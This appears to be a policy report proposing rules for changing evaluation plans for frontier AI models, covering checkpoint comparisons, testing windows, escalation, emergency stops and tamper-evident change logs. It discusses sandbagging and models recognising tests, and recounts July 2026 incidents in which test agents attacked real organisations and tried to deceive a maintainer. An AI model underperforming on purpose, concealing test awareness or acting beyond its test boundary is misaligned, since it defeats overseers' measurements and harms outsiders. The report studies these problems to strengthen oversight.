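| Trigger | The developer replaces the checkpoint after testing has begun | A tester reports a listed fault, such as a missing file or a grader that rejects correct answers | The model solves at least 4 of 80 tasks in the second half of its token budget |
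| Measurement | Both checkpoints attempt 200 anchor tasks with the same harness and budget | Two reviewers who don't know the score check the task, mixed in with others chosen at random | The run records show how many tokens each solution took |
| Response | If the scores differ by 10 points or more, rerun every test; otherwise keep the old results and label them | If both reviewers confirm the fault, drop the task for every model and report the score with and without it | Continue the unfinished runs and apply the threshold already set for the larger budget |
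| Permitted range | No new tools, and no training aimed at the abilities under test | At most 6 of 120 tasks | One increase, from 10 million to 100 million tokens, on a closed network |
| Expiry | After two replacements | When the institute delivers its report | Two working days before the report is due |
| Who confirms | The institute's results keeper | The two reviewers | The coordinator |

Dropping broken tasks could still change the outcome. In the earlier example with 120 tasks, removing six solved ones brought the score down to the threshold. Both sides should accept such a result if the reviewers followed the rule. But the testers who report faults may well know the score, so the rule should also require them to check failed tasks as carefully as solved ones.

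The budget rule needs a minimum number of late solutions because the score can't fall as the budget grows. A task that the model solves with 4 million tokens also counts as solved at 10 million, so without a minimum, one late success would be enough to label the score "still rising".

Testers should also continue the unfinished runs rather than restart them. Suppose that 50 of the 80 tasks failed, and that the model would solve a tenth of those 50 on a second try with the original budget. Fresh attempts at the failed tasks would then add about five successes even if the extra tokens made no difference. If the harness can't resume a run, testers should repeat all 80 tasks with the larger budget.

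Two or more rules may apply at once, so the plan should state the order in which to apply them. Testers could remove broken tasks first, then compare the checkpoints on the remaining anchor tasks, and only then extend the budget. In any other order, they might spend a day extending runs on a checkpoint they were about to abandon.

### How often the checkpoint rule would work

A rule that requires a full rerun only when results differ by at least 10 points would miss most smaller changes, including some that matter.

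Suppose the old checkpoint solves 40% of the anchor tasks. If each checkpoint ran its own random set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 4.9 points. If the new checkpoint is truly 5 points better, the measured difference would have to exceed the true difference by 5 points, or about one standard error, to trigger a rerun. That would happen only about 16% of the time.

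Under the proposed rule, though, both checkpoints attempt the same tasks. Most tasks are easy for both or hard for both, so much of the chance variation cancels out. The remaining uncertainty depends on how many tasks only one checkpoint solves. Suppose this is true of 30 of the 200 tasks, or 15%. For a true rise of 5 points, the new checkpoint would typically solve 20 of these and the old one the other 10. The standard error is then √((0.15 − 0.05²) / 200), or about 2.7 points.

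This greater precision makes the 10-point trigger worse at catching a 5-point rise, which it would now do only 3% of the time, because random error is less likely to push the measured rise up to the trigger. But the precision also allows a lower trigger without many false alarms. The table gives the chance of a full rerun under each version, counting a difference in either direction.

| True change | 10-point trigger, different tasks | 10-point trigger, same tasks | 5-point trigger, different tasks | 5-point trigger, same tasks |
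|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Under 0.1% | 31% | 7% |
| 5-point rise | 16% | 3% | 52% | 50% |
| 10-point rise | 50% | 50% | 85% | 97% |

A 5-point trigger on the same tasks looks like the best of these four. It still misses half of all 5-point rises, and only adding tasks can reduce those misses without causing more false alarms. To catch a 5-point rise 80% of the time and rerun the tests needlessly only 5% of the time, the two sides would need about 470 tasks if both checkpoints ran the same ones, or about 1,530 for each checkpoint if they ran different ones. The trigger would be about 3.5 points in both cases. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

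The 15% figure is a guess, but the institute could estimate part of it before the new checkpoint arrives by running the old checkpoint on the anchor tasks twice. The number of tasks with different results would show how much the model varies by chance. The institute could also try the rule on two earlier models whose full results it already has.

The size of change that matters depends on how close the old checkpoint's score on the main test was to the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a 5-point rise from 20% matters little, but the same rise from 46% would take the model past the threshold. The plan could therefore set the trigger by a formula that permits a smaller difference the closer the old score is to the threshold.

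### Models that count as "similarly safe"

Developers already use comparisons like this to decide how much testing a whole new model needs. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a decision rule for this. If comparison with a reference model shows that a new model meets the criteria for a "similarly safe or safer" model, the developer may evaluate it less thoroughly than would otherwise be required.

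The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers make such comparisons in practice, though it isn't a guide to the Code. A new model can pass if it is broadly less capable than a model that developers have judged safe without safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards have made safe, provided it will have similar ones. The safeguards need to be similar because a weakened filter, for example, would make the new model less safe than the equally capable earlier one.

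The comparison depends on the benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on both models. The Forum wants benchmarks that track general ability and still separate strong models from weak ones. On a test that has become too easy, two models may score 97% and 98% even though one is much more capable. The Forum also warns that models can perform similarly on general tests while one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk, such as a particular laboratory skill. Developers also need to separate inability from refusals, since a model that refuses more questions can look less capable than it is.

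"Similar" is the hardest word to apply in such criteria, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. With the 10-point trigger and different tasks, a model that was 5 points better would pass as similar 84% of the time, so the rule rewards a developer for measuring badly.

One remedy would be to reverse the burden of proof, so that testers would rerun everything unless the results ruled out a 10-point rise with 95% confidence. If each model were tested on a different set of 200 tasks, the measured rise would have to be below about 2 points to avoid a rerun. If both were tested on the same 200 tasks and their results differed on 15% of them, the measured rise could be as high as 5.5 points. A model that hadn't changed would avoid the rerun about 65% of the time with different tasks and 98% of the time with the same ones, so the developer would have a reason to want a precise test.

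The reference should be the last model that went through the full evaluation, because small rises from one model to the next can add up, just as small changes to a plan can. The developer would have to keep that model running, which costs money but makes it possible to add new benchmarks later and test both models on them.

### Events that nobody planned for

Any list of rules will be incomplete. Nobody is likely to have written a rule for agents that leave their test environment and attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Adding rules helps only up to a point, because both sides have to negotiate each one before they have seen the model, and longer lists are more likely to contain contradictions. The FDA's advice to include only a limited number of specific changes seems right here too.

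An event can also fit the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Suppose the developer's new checkpoint is much better at working with other copies of itself. All 200 anchor tasks use a single copy of the model, so the scores hardly change and the rule allows the old results to stand. The permitted range would catch this only if someone had thought to exclude changes in how copies cooperate.

It would help to give each side a limited right to stop a rule from taking effect. To use it, that side would have to name a relevant difference that the measurement couldn't detect, and the matter would then become an ordinary change request. The right should not cover results that a side merely finds surprising, because then the rule would apply only when neither side objected. The change log would show if one side kept stopping rules.

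### Triggers that people can game

Once both sides know a trigger, either can try to avoid it or set it off. A developer that had seen the anchor tasks could train the new checkpoint to do well or badly on them, either deliberately or by accident if the tasks leaked into its training data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop their developers from learning too much about it.

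An institute could keep a large pool of secret tasks and draw 200 at random for each comparison. Both checkpoints would run the same tasks, so the comparison would stay precise. The tasks would have to be new to both checkpoints, because an old checkpoint that had seen them in training would score too high and hide an improvement in the new one.

Retests are easier to exploit than training. Under the FDA's guidance, a company may repeat a failed test if it traces the failure to something outside the plan. That makes sense when a server has crashed, but a developer can nearly always find something odd about an unwelcome run. If a model has a 50% chance of triggering a full rerun, one unjustified retest cuts the chance to 25%, and two cut it to 12.5%. The plan should list the faults that justify a retest and have the coordinator check every run for them before anyone sees the scores.

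The institute can also game triggers. It could choose cyber tasks that nearly always take a long time, so that the budget rule would almost certainly apply. This is less worrying when the larger budget reveals a real ability, but the developer should still be able to check the rule against an older model's results before signing.

### Models that recognise a test

A rule is reliable only if the measurement reflects what the model can do, which it may not if the model can tell when testers are evaluating it. Suppose the new checkpoint could solve 50% of the anchor tasks but deliberately fails a fifth of those it could solve, which is called sandbagging. It would score 40%, the same as the old checkpoint, and the rule would allow the old results to stand.

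Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, according to OpenAI's playbook. Apollo put the model in situations where it understood that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered nearly every question correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that the model recognised an alignment test. The figure was 0% in comparison samples without those consequences.

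This makes GPT-5.5's good behaviour less informative, because a model that recognises the test may be behaving well for that reason. It is not evidence that GPT-5.5 hid its abilities, since its scores were close to perfect. A rule based only on scores would not have taken test recognition into account.

The checkpoint rule could include a second trigger, based on how often each checkpoint's reasoning mentions being tested. If that rate rose from 5% to 25%, for example, the old results would not carry over automatically. People should then decide whether the results still apply, because nobody knows how much to adjust a score for a model's awareness of the test. The institute would need access to the model's reasoning, and both sides would have to agree on that access before testing.

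Even then, the count covers only what the model writes down. If the developer trains the model further, it might mention tests less often without becoming less able to recognise them. An unexplained fall in the count should therefore trigger the same review as a rise.

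## Deadlines, deadlock and emergency changes

Pre-agreed rules won't cover every change, and each request that needs a human decision uses up part of the testing window. Many windows last only about a week, so a slow decision can have the same effect as a refusal.

### How long testing windows last

Developers and institutes sometimes publish how long outside testers had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the published figures up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table gives the figures for 2025 and 2026.

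| Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
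| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |

Eight of the eleven entries come to eight days or less. The entries may not be typical, because developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had. Some also count days of access, while others count days of work. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks may be the same period, if OpenAI counted only working days. An evaluation plan should therefore define what it means by a day.

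Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Most material changes to an evaluation plan require at least one of these. Apollo Research, for example, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

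The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators enough time to design, adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement, but because it is only an example, a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time. None of the evaluations in the table lasted that long. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before launch.

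Longer windows would help, but they would also lead to more change requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so the version evaluators tested may differ too much from the one the developer releases.

### What each review costs

A simple sum estimates how many testing days the changes to a plan will cost:

days lost = the sum, over all changes, of (review days × share of testing that must wait + rerun days)

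Suppose an evaluation has a 21-day window, the length of METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and three changes each need three days of review and one day of reruns. If all testing stops during each review, the changes use up 3 × (3 × 1 + 1) = 12 days, more than half the window. If only a quarter of the testing has to wait, they use up the equivalent of 3 × (3 × 0.25 + 1) = 5.25 days. That is tolerable in a 21-day window, but it would have been about two-thirds of the eight days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.5.

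The next table compares two ways of saving time.

| Three changes | Days lost if all testing waits | Days lost if a quarter waits |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of review and one rerun day each | 12 | 5.25 |
| One day of review and one rerun day each | 6 | 3.75 |
| Three days of review each, then one rerun day for all three | 10 | 3.25 |

Faster reviews save the most time if all testing stops during a review. If testers can continue with three-quarters of the plan, reruns cause most of the delay, so applying all three changes before rerunning anything saves more time. But then testers can't tell which change affected the score unless they also try each one separately on a few tasks.

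The calculation assumes that reviews don't overlap, that testers have something useful to do while they wait, and that reruns are quick. If a change late in the window invalidates one of the longer tests with human experts, there won't be time to repeat it, even if the decision is immediate.

Testers can also carry on under the old plan while they wait, as long as nobody thinks the old settings are unsafe. They waste that work only if the change is approved. If deciders approve 70% of requests, then in the example where a quarter of testing waits, the expected time lost falls from 5.25 days to about 4.6. The drawbacks are extra computing costs and more results coming in before the decision, which makes the decision harder to trust.

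### Response times

The FDA allows itself 45 days to review the design of a drug trial, which is longer than any of the testing windows in the table. A joint plan needs a much faster review. One proposal is to give the two deciders one-twentieth of the testing window to rule on a material change. For a window of 20 working days, the limits would be as follows.

| Step (proposal) | Who acts | Time limit |
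|---|---|---|
| Check that the form is complete | Coordinator | 2 working hours |
| Choose the route | One sorter from each side | 2 working hours |
| Change that needs only recording | Tester | Record it the same day, without waiting |
| Change under an existing rule | The person named in the rule | Half a working day to confirm the trigger |
| Material change | Two deciders | 1 working day |
| Emergency change | Whoever sees the danger | Act at once and tell the other side within an hour |

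The time limits for decisions should shrink with the testing window. With a window of ten working days, the deciders would have half a day. With the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, they would have just over an hour. Nobody can judge a new scoring rule properly in that time, so a plan for such a short window should rely on pre-agreed rules and leave most other material changes for the next model. If a test turns out to be faulty, the institute can describe the fault in its report instead of repairing the test.

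The deciders' time limit would start once the sorters have chosen the route. If the coordinator hasn't checked the form within two hours, it should count as complete, because otherwise a coordinator from one side could hold back the other side's requests.

The clock could stop once per request, when a decider asks a specific question that only the proposer can answer, and restart when the answer arrives. It shouldn't stop while someone waits for a colleague, including a company lawyer, so each side would have to arrange for legal and security advice before testing began.

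Time zones can double these limits. London is usually eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so London offices close as San Francisco offices open, and a single question and answer can take a day. Each side could name someone to work overlapping hours during the testing window. This would be tiring over several months but seems manageable for a few weeks.

### What silence means

The plan must also specify what happens if a deadline passes without an answer. Each of the three possible defaults rewards some kind of delay.

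If silence means approval, the side that receives a request has a strong reason to answer it. But the side making the request may be tempted to file it late on a Friday, or to send ten at once and hope the other side misses one. If the deadline isn't extended while questions are pending, the side making the request can also gain by answering them slowly.

If silence counts as rejection, a party that prefers the current plan can keep it by not responding to proposed changes. Like the unanimity rule for joint boards, this mostly favours the developer.

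Under the third default, the proposer goes ahead and marks the result as unapproved. Testing continues, and readers can see that the two sides never agreed on the method. However, a developer that expects a bad result may stay silent so that the label makes the result easier to dismiss. The label should therefore include the reason the change wasn't approved, because readers will judge a result differently if the developer missed a deadline than if it objected that half the tasks were broken.

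None of these defaults can make a developer hand over a checkpoint. A developer who doesn't respond to a request for access has in effect refused it, whichever default the plan sets, and the plan can only make that refusal visible. It therefore seems better to choose a different default for each kind of change.

| Change | If the other side doesn't answer (proposal) |
|---|---|
| The institute's test methods | The institute decides without the developer's comments |
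| More tools or network access for the model, or fewer safeguards | The change is rejected |
| A new checkpoint or more access for the institute | The request goes to the board as an unexplained refusal |
| What the developer must do at a given score | The old promise stands, and the institute may report the new result marked as unapproved |

Rejection is the safer default for changes that add danger, because a mistake could harm outsiders who had no say in the plan. But this default lets a developer block a useful test by ignoring the request. The institute should report when this happens and limit its conclusions accordingly.

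### Deadlock

In a deadlock, both sides have answered but disagree, so waiting longer may achieve nothing. A proposed escalation path would send the disagreement from the two deciders to the board, and then to one executive from each side, with one-twentieth of the window for each level. If the executives can't agree, the same default applies as when one side doesn't respond, but the institute can report the reasons both sides gave.

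Taking a dispute through all three levels uses at most three days of a 20-working-day window. Requests therefore have a last date. If the new runs would take four days and the report one, a proposer who expects a dispute would have to file by the end of day 12. That leaves days 13 to 15 for the three levels, days 16 to 19 for the runs and day 20 for the report. After day 12, the institute could still describe the problem in its report, but it shouldn't expect to fix it.

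Charnock and colleagues propose a similar order of escalation in their paper on embedded assessments. Evaluators would take serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body. Charnock and colleagues warn that the senior employee may have reasons to play down difficult findings, or may lack the authority to get an expensive response.

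Their escalation ladder is for findings, which can wait longer than changes to a test. A board of directors can rarely meet within a day to discuss a token budget, but the plan could reasonably reserve for the board the decision on whether to launch while a serious dispute is still open. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that taking a dispute to government is harder to arrange while testing is voluntary, since it might make developers less willing to take part. If the tester is UK AISI or CAISI, a government body is already one of the parties, so an appeal would have to go to another part of government.

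Some problems can be solved without a formal escalation process. When METR found a bug in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents during the pilot in March 2026, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public report on the pilot describes no such process. But Anthropic presumably wanted the bug fixed as much as METR did, so we can learn little from this case about what happens when the two sides want different things.

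### If release day comes first

If a dispute is still open when the developer wants to launch, the developer can delay, release the model more narrowly, or release it as planned and disclose the dispute. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer makes this choice alone. The plan could require the developer to choose at least two working days before the launch and give its reasons in writing, so that the decision isn't made by default.

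Delaying a launch makes most sense when a few more days of testing could settle the disagreement and the result might trigger stronger safeguards. If the developer and the institute disagree about what a test means, more runs may not resolve the dispute, and the delay would then serve no purpose.

A narrower release has a recent precedent, although it didn't result from a dispute over testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that, at the US government's request, the company began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI later said it used the preview to test and strengthen its safeguards with those partners and expert organisations before the general launch. An institute could use such a period to finish disputed tests, but the two sides would need to agree which results the general release depends on. Otherwise, they will have the same dispute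 a few weeks later, with more customers waiting.

The third choice is the least burdensome for the developer, but it works only if the institute is free to describe the dispute. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A developer with that power could refuse to let an institute publish an awkward disagreement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep editorial control and publish unresolved disagreements alongside their findings.

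Both sides could outline the disclosure before testing starts. It might name the request, give each side's reasons in no more than 100 words, and list the results that depend on the request. The developer could check the disclosure for secrets but couldn't remove it. If the institute thinks the dispute leaves it without enough evidence, it should decline to give a conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

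A developer that wants to launch on time could also apply the safeguards that the less favourable result would require, and remove them later if the dispute is resolved in its favour. This might inconvenience some users for a few weeks, but it would make the launch much easier to defend. The EU's code takes a similar approach to missing evidence. If a developer can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

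### The incidents of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine cyber evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave seven models a hacking challenge, in a total of 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Both choices were common practice in tests of a model's full ability.

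In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

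On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes. Within about an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

Narayan, the British AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had "caught it and stopped it quickly". That is a fair description of the hour after the alarm, but the agents' behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. Someone watching the runs live might have stopped it days sooner, whereas a faster response to the alarm could have stopped it less than an hour sooner. AISI relied on its general security monitoring and had no live monitoring built for this evaluation.

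The agents reached the internet through access that AISI had given them, not by breaking out of their test environment. The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. But better prompts would not have been enough, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

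AISI now requires active justification for internet access. It is also adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has an intended solution. It planned an independent review by METR. The two organisations were still working out the review's scope when AISI published its report.

That month, Irregular, a company that tests cyber abilities for OpenAI, meant to run a test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the environment connected. According to OpenAI (2026), the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model exploited the real website, mistaking it for part of the test. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations, and the owners of affected systems were also warned. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its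 audit was still under way.

A change procedure could have helped at UK AISI more than at Irregular. AISI chose its settings deliberately, but based them on an outdated view of what models would do. If permission for internet access had lapsed whenever a more capable model arrived, someone would have had to argue for it again. Nobody at Irregular asked for a change, so no reviewer could have rejected one. Irregular needed a check before each run that the test environment was offline.

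OpenAI responded on 4 August by promising to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The review was to cover how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, how it agrees the scope of a test, and when a test should stop. OpenAI also promised clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it about the incident at AISI on 3 August, six days after the alarm. AISI was still working through the runs and may not have known at first that an OpenAI model was involved. But the delay mattered because until a developer hears about an incident, it can't search its own records or warn the other institutes testing the same model.

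### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

The emergency route skips approval because a mistaken stop wastes little testing time. Suppose that checking a false alarm takes two hours. If there is a 1% chance that the alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile whenever the harm would be worse than losing 200 hours of testing, or 25 working days. That is longer than any testing window in the table, and an attack on a real organisation is clearly worse than losing the whole evaluation. Even five false alarms in a window of 20 working days would take up only ten hours, about 6% of the time.

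As a proposal, the rule could work as follows.

1. Anyone who runs or watches the tests, on either side, may stop them if the model acts outside the agreed boundary, if monitoring fails, or if the settings turn out to differ from the plan.
2. That person stops every run with the same settings, even if only one has raised an alarm. At UK AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.
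3. Staff isolate the machines but keep their contents, so that reviewers can see what happened.
4. The side that stopped the tests tells the other within an hour, even if it knows only which tests have stopped.
5. Both sides review the stop within one working day. Restarting with new settings counts as a material change, and both sides must approve it.

The review should also cover earlier runs with the same settings, because the first incident noticed may not be the first that happened. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past runs, The Indian Express reports, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations too. Nobody should criticize testers for a false alarm raised in good faith, or they will wait until they are certain before reporting a problem.

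Short evaluation windows discourage institutes from stopping in an emergency. If an institute has three working days, a one-day pause takes up a third of its testing time, and the launch date doesn't move. The developer could agree beforehand to add back up to two days lost to emergency stops. The two-day limit and the written review should leave the developer little reason to worry that an institute would invent emergencies to delay a launch.

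A developer could also misuse the rule by cutting off access to end a test that was going badly. The developer should therefore have to name the danger when it notifies the institute. If the review finds no danger and the developer still won't restore access, the stop counts as an ordinary refusal and goes straight to the board.

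## The change log and what is published from it

The change log is the dated record of every request to change the evaluation plan, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Months later, it may be the only way to find out why twelve tasks were removed from a test or why a developer cut off access for a day. The design described here is a proposal, and the evidence that evaluators need such a log comes mainly from medicine and psychology, where researchers have long written plans in advance and often departed from them without telling readers.

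### When nobody reports the changes

Before a clinical trial starts, its researchers should register the outcomes they will measure. If they measure twenty outcomes and report the five that look best, a useless drug can seem to work. For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials, published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, against the trials' original plans.

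On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, which matter most to a trial's conclusion. They also added about five outcomes each without saying they were new. The COMPare team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, objected that COMPare often used a trial's first registry entry as its standard, although such entries can be vague or out of date, and that it ignored later amendments. COMPare replied that researchers may change their outcomes, but the reporting standard that the journals had endorsed requires them to declare and explain the changes. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol, so outsiders often couldn't settle the dispute. A dated list of amendments would have shown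 what the plan was at each point and when it changed.

Psychologists have also departed from their plans without fully disclosing it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none. Most departures concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding data, or the statistical analysis.

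This small sample from one journal covered some of the first psychologists to use preregistration. The counts don't show how many departures affected a conclusion, and Claesen and colleagues accept that departing from a plan is sometimes right. But excluding data is much like dropping tasks from an AI evaluation, and the psychologists often did it without telling readers, even though anyone could have checked their public plans.

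### What AI evaluators leave out

Many published AI evaluations omit basic facts that a reader would need to notice a change. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the tests. Among full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their own audit and report that one of their hypotheses failed its test, a result that someone switching outcomes would have left out.

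*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 100,000 published results into a common format. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

Their framework for a full report includes preregistration of the design, a protocol written before the run, and any adaptations during it, but their tool collects only items that evaluators are likely to publish. It leaves commitments made before a run, and fixes made during one, to separate systems such as preregistration sites. That is sensible for a tool that gathers public data, since many blank fields would put people off, but it means someone else has to keep the record of changes.

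The tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss models come closest to a record from both sides. OpenAI gave its own account of the recommendations it received. METR, one of the outside assessors, also published a summary on 23 October 2025, according to its *Featured Research* page, about eleven weeks after the models' release. A joint log would hold both accounts from the start, so neither side would have to rely on the other to record what it had asked for.

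### What an entry contains

Each entry would begin with the request form, and the coordinator would add what happened to the request. The table shows a hypothetical completed entry. It continues the earlier example, in which a model solved 63 of 120 tasks and the developer had to add safeguards if the score was above 50%.

| Field (proposal) | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 14, from the developer's test lead: drop twelve solved tasks |
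| Plan version | 1.3 before, 1.4 after |
| Times | Requested on day 6 at 10:15 UTC; decided on day 7 at 09:30 UTC |
| Deciders | The institute's decider ruled, after hearing the developer's decider |
| Results seen | Test lead: the total score and which tasks the model solved. Institute's decider: none. Developer's decider: the company's own tests of the same checkpoint |
| Reason | The answers to the twelve tasks were in the model's training data |
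| Decision | Drop the twelve, and also seven failed tasks that no correct answer could pass |
| Alternatives rejected | Keep all 120 tasks (52.5%); drop only the twelve (47.2%) |
| Dissent | The developer's decider believes that two of the seven tasks are solvable; keeping them would give 49.5% |
| Tests rerun | None; testers rescored an older model on the remaining 101 tasks |
| Effect on the conclusion | The score falls from 52.5% to 50.5%, and the developer must still add safeguards |

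The rejected alternatives show that the original request would have removed the developer's obligation. The dissent is even more useful because it shows that the obligation now depends on two disputed tasks. A reader who saw only the final score of 50.5% would learn neither fact.

The institute's decider hadn't seen any scores, so the results keeper would add the percentages after the ruling. The coordinator would also log emergency stops, changes made under pre-agreed rules, and changes that only had to be recorded. Most of these would need only a line or two.

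Nobody should edit an old entry, even to fix a mistake. A correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one. If someone records an event late, as can easily happen in an emergency, the entry should give both the time of the event and the time of writing.

### Matching copies that neither side can quietly edit

Both sides should hold a full copy of the log. If the copies later differ, the two sides will know that someone has changed one of them, but not which one. They can find out with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a text of any length. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same SHA-256 hash.

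A proposed routine would link the entries in a chain:

1. When the coordinator closes an entry, each side computes a hash from the text of the entry and the hash of the entry before it.
2. The two sides check that their hashes match.
3. Each side adds a digital signature to the hash and sends it to the other.
4. At the end of the day, the coordinator sends the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it with the date and time.

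The hash of entry n is hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function and eₙ is the entry's text. Suppose the log has 20 entries, and someone at the developer later deletes the dissent from entry 14. The hash of entry 14 changes, and so do the hashes of entries 15 to 20, because each hash depends on the one before. The developer's copy no longer produces the final hash that the developer signed, but the institute's copy still does.

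These checks show that the text hasn't changed since both sides signed it, but not that it is true. If the developer's test lead had falsely claimed to have seen no scores, entry 14 would still pass every check. The chain also can't reveal a phone call that nobody logged. Consecutive request numbers would expose a deleted request, but not one that someone talked a tester out of filing.

Timestamps have a similar limit. If the service signed a request at 11:00 and the run ended at 14:00, the proposer must have written the request before the final score existed, but could still have watched the first half of the run. The outside service matters most if the developer and the institute both want to hide something. Together they could write a new log and sign new hashes for it, but the new hashes wouldn't match those the service had already signed.

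The log also has to cover material that one side won't show the other, such as the text of the institute's secret tasks. The institute could keep that text in a sealed file and put only the file's hash in the log. If a dispute arose later, the institute could give an auditor the file, and the auditor could check it against the logged hash to confirm that the tasks hadn't been rewritten since the hash was logged.

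Hashes could also make redacted extracts easier to trust. The coordinator would compute a separate hash for each of the eleven fields and combine them into the hash of the entry. An auditor who received nine fields, and only the hashes of the other two, could recompute the entry's hash and confirm that nobody had reworded the nine. Each field would need a long random number added to it before hashing. Otherwise, someone could work out a redacted field by hashing likely answers, such as "approved" and "rejected", and seeing which one matched.

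### Three levels of disclosure

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers. The table is a proposal for applying this idea to a change log.

| | Full log: developer and institute | Extract: auditor or regulator | Summary: public |
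|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | All | All material changes and emergency stops, and a random sample of the rest | All material changes, and a count of every type of request |
| Tasks | Task numbers, with secret text in sealed files | The type of fault, with sealed files opened on request | How many tasks changed, and why |
| Scores | Every result that the two sides have shared | The score under each alternative considered | The score before and after, and under any dissenting view |
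| People | Names | Roles, and what each person had seen | Which side decided, and whether it had seen scores |
| Dissent | In full | In full | A short statement from each side |

In the hypothetical case, the public summary of request 14 might read as follows:

> The institute removed 19 of the 120 tasks after the proposer had seen the score. Twelve had answers in the model's training data, and seven were impossible to pass. The score fell from 52.5% to 50.5% (95% confidence interval: about 41% to 60%), still above the 50% threshold. The developer disputes two of the removals. Keeping them would put the score at 49.5%, below the threshold.

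ISED advises including a confidence interval with almost every result. Here, the interval shows that the disputed point is tiny compared with the uncertainty from using only 101 tasks, and that neither score puts the model clearly on one side of the threshold.

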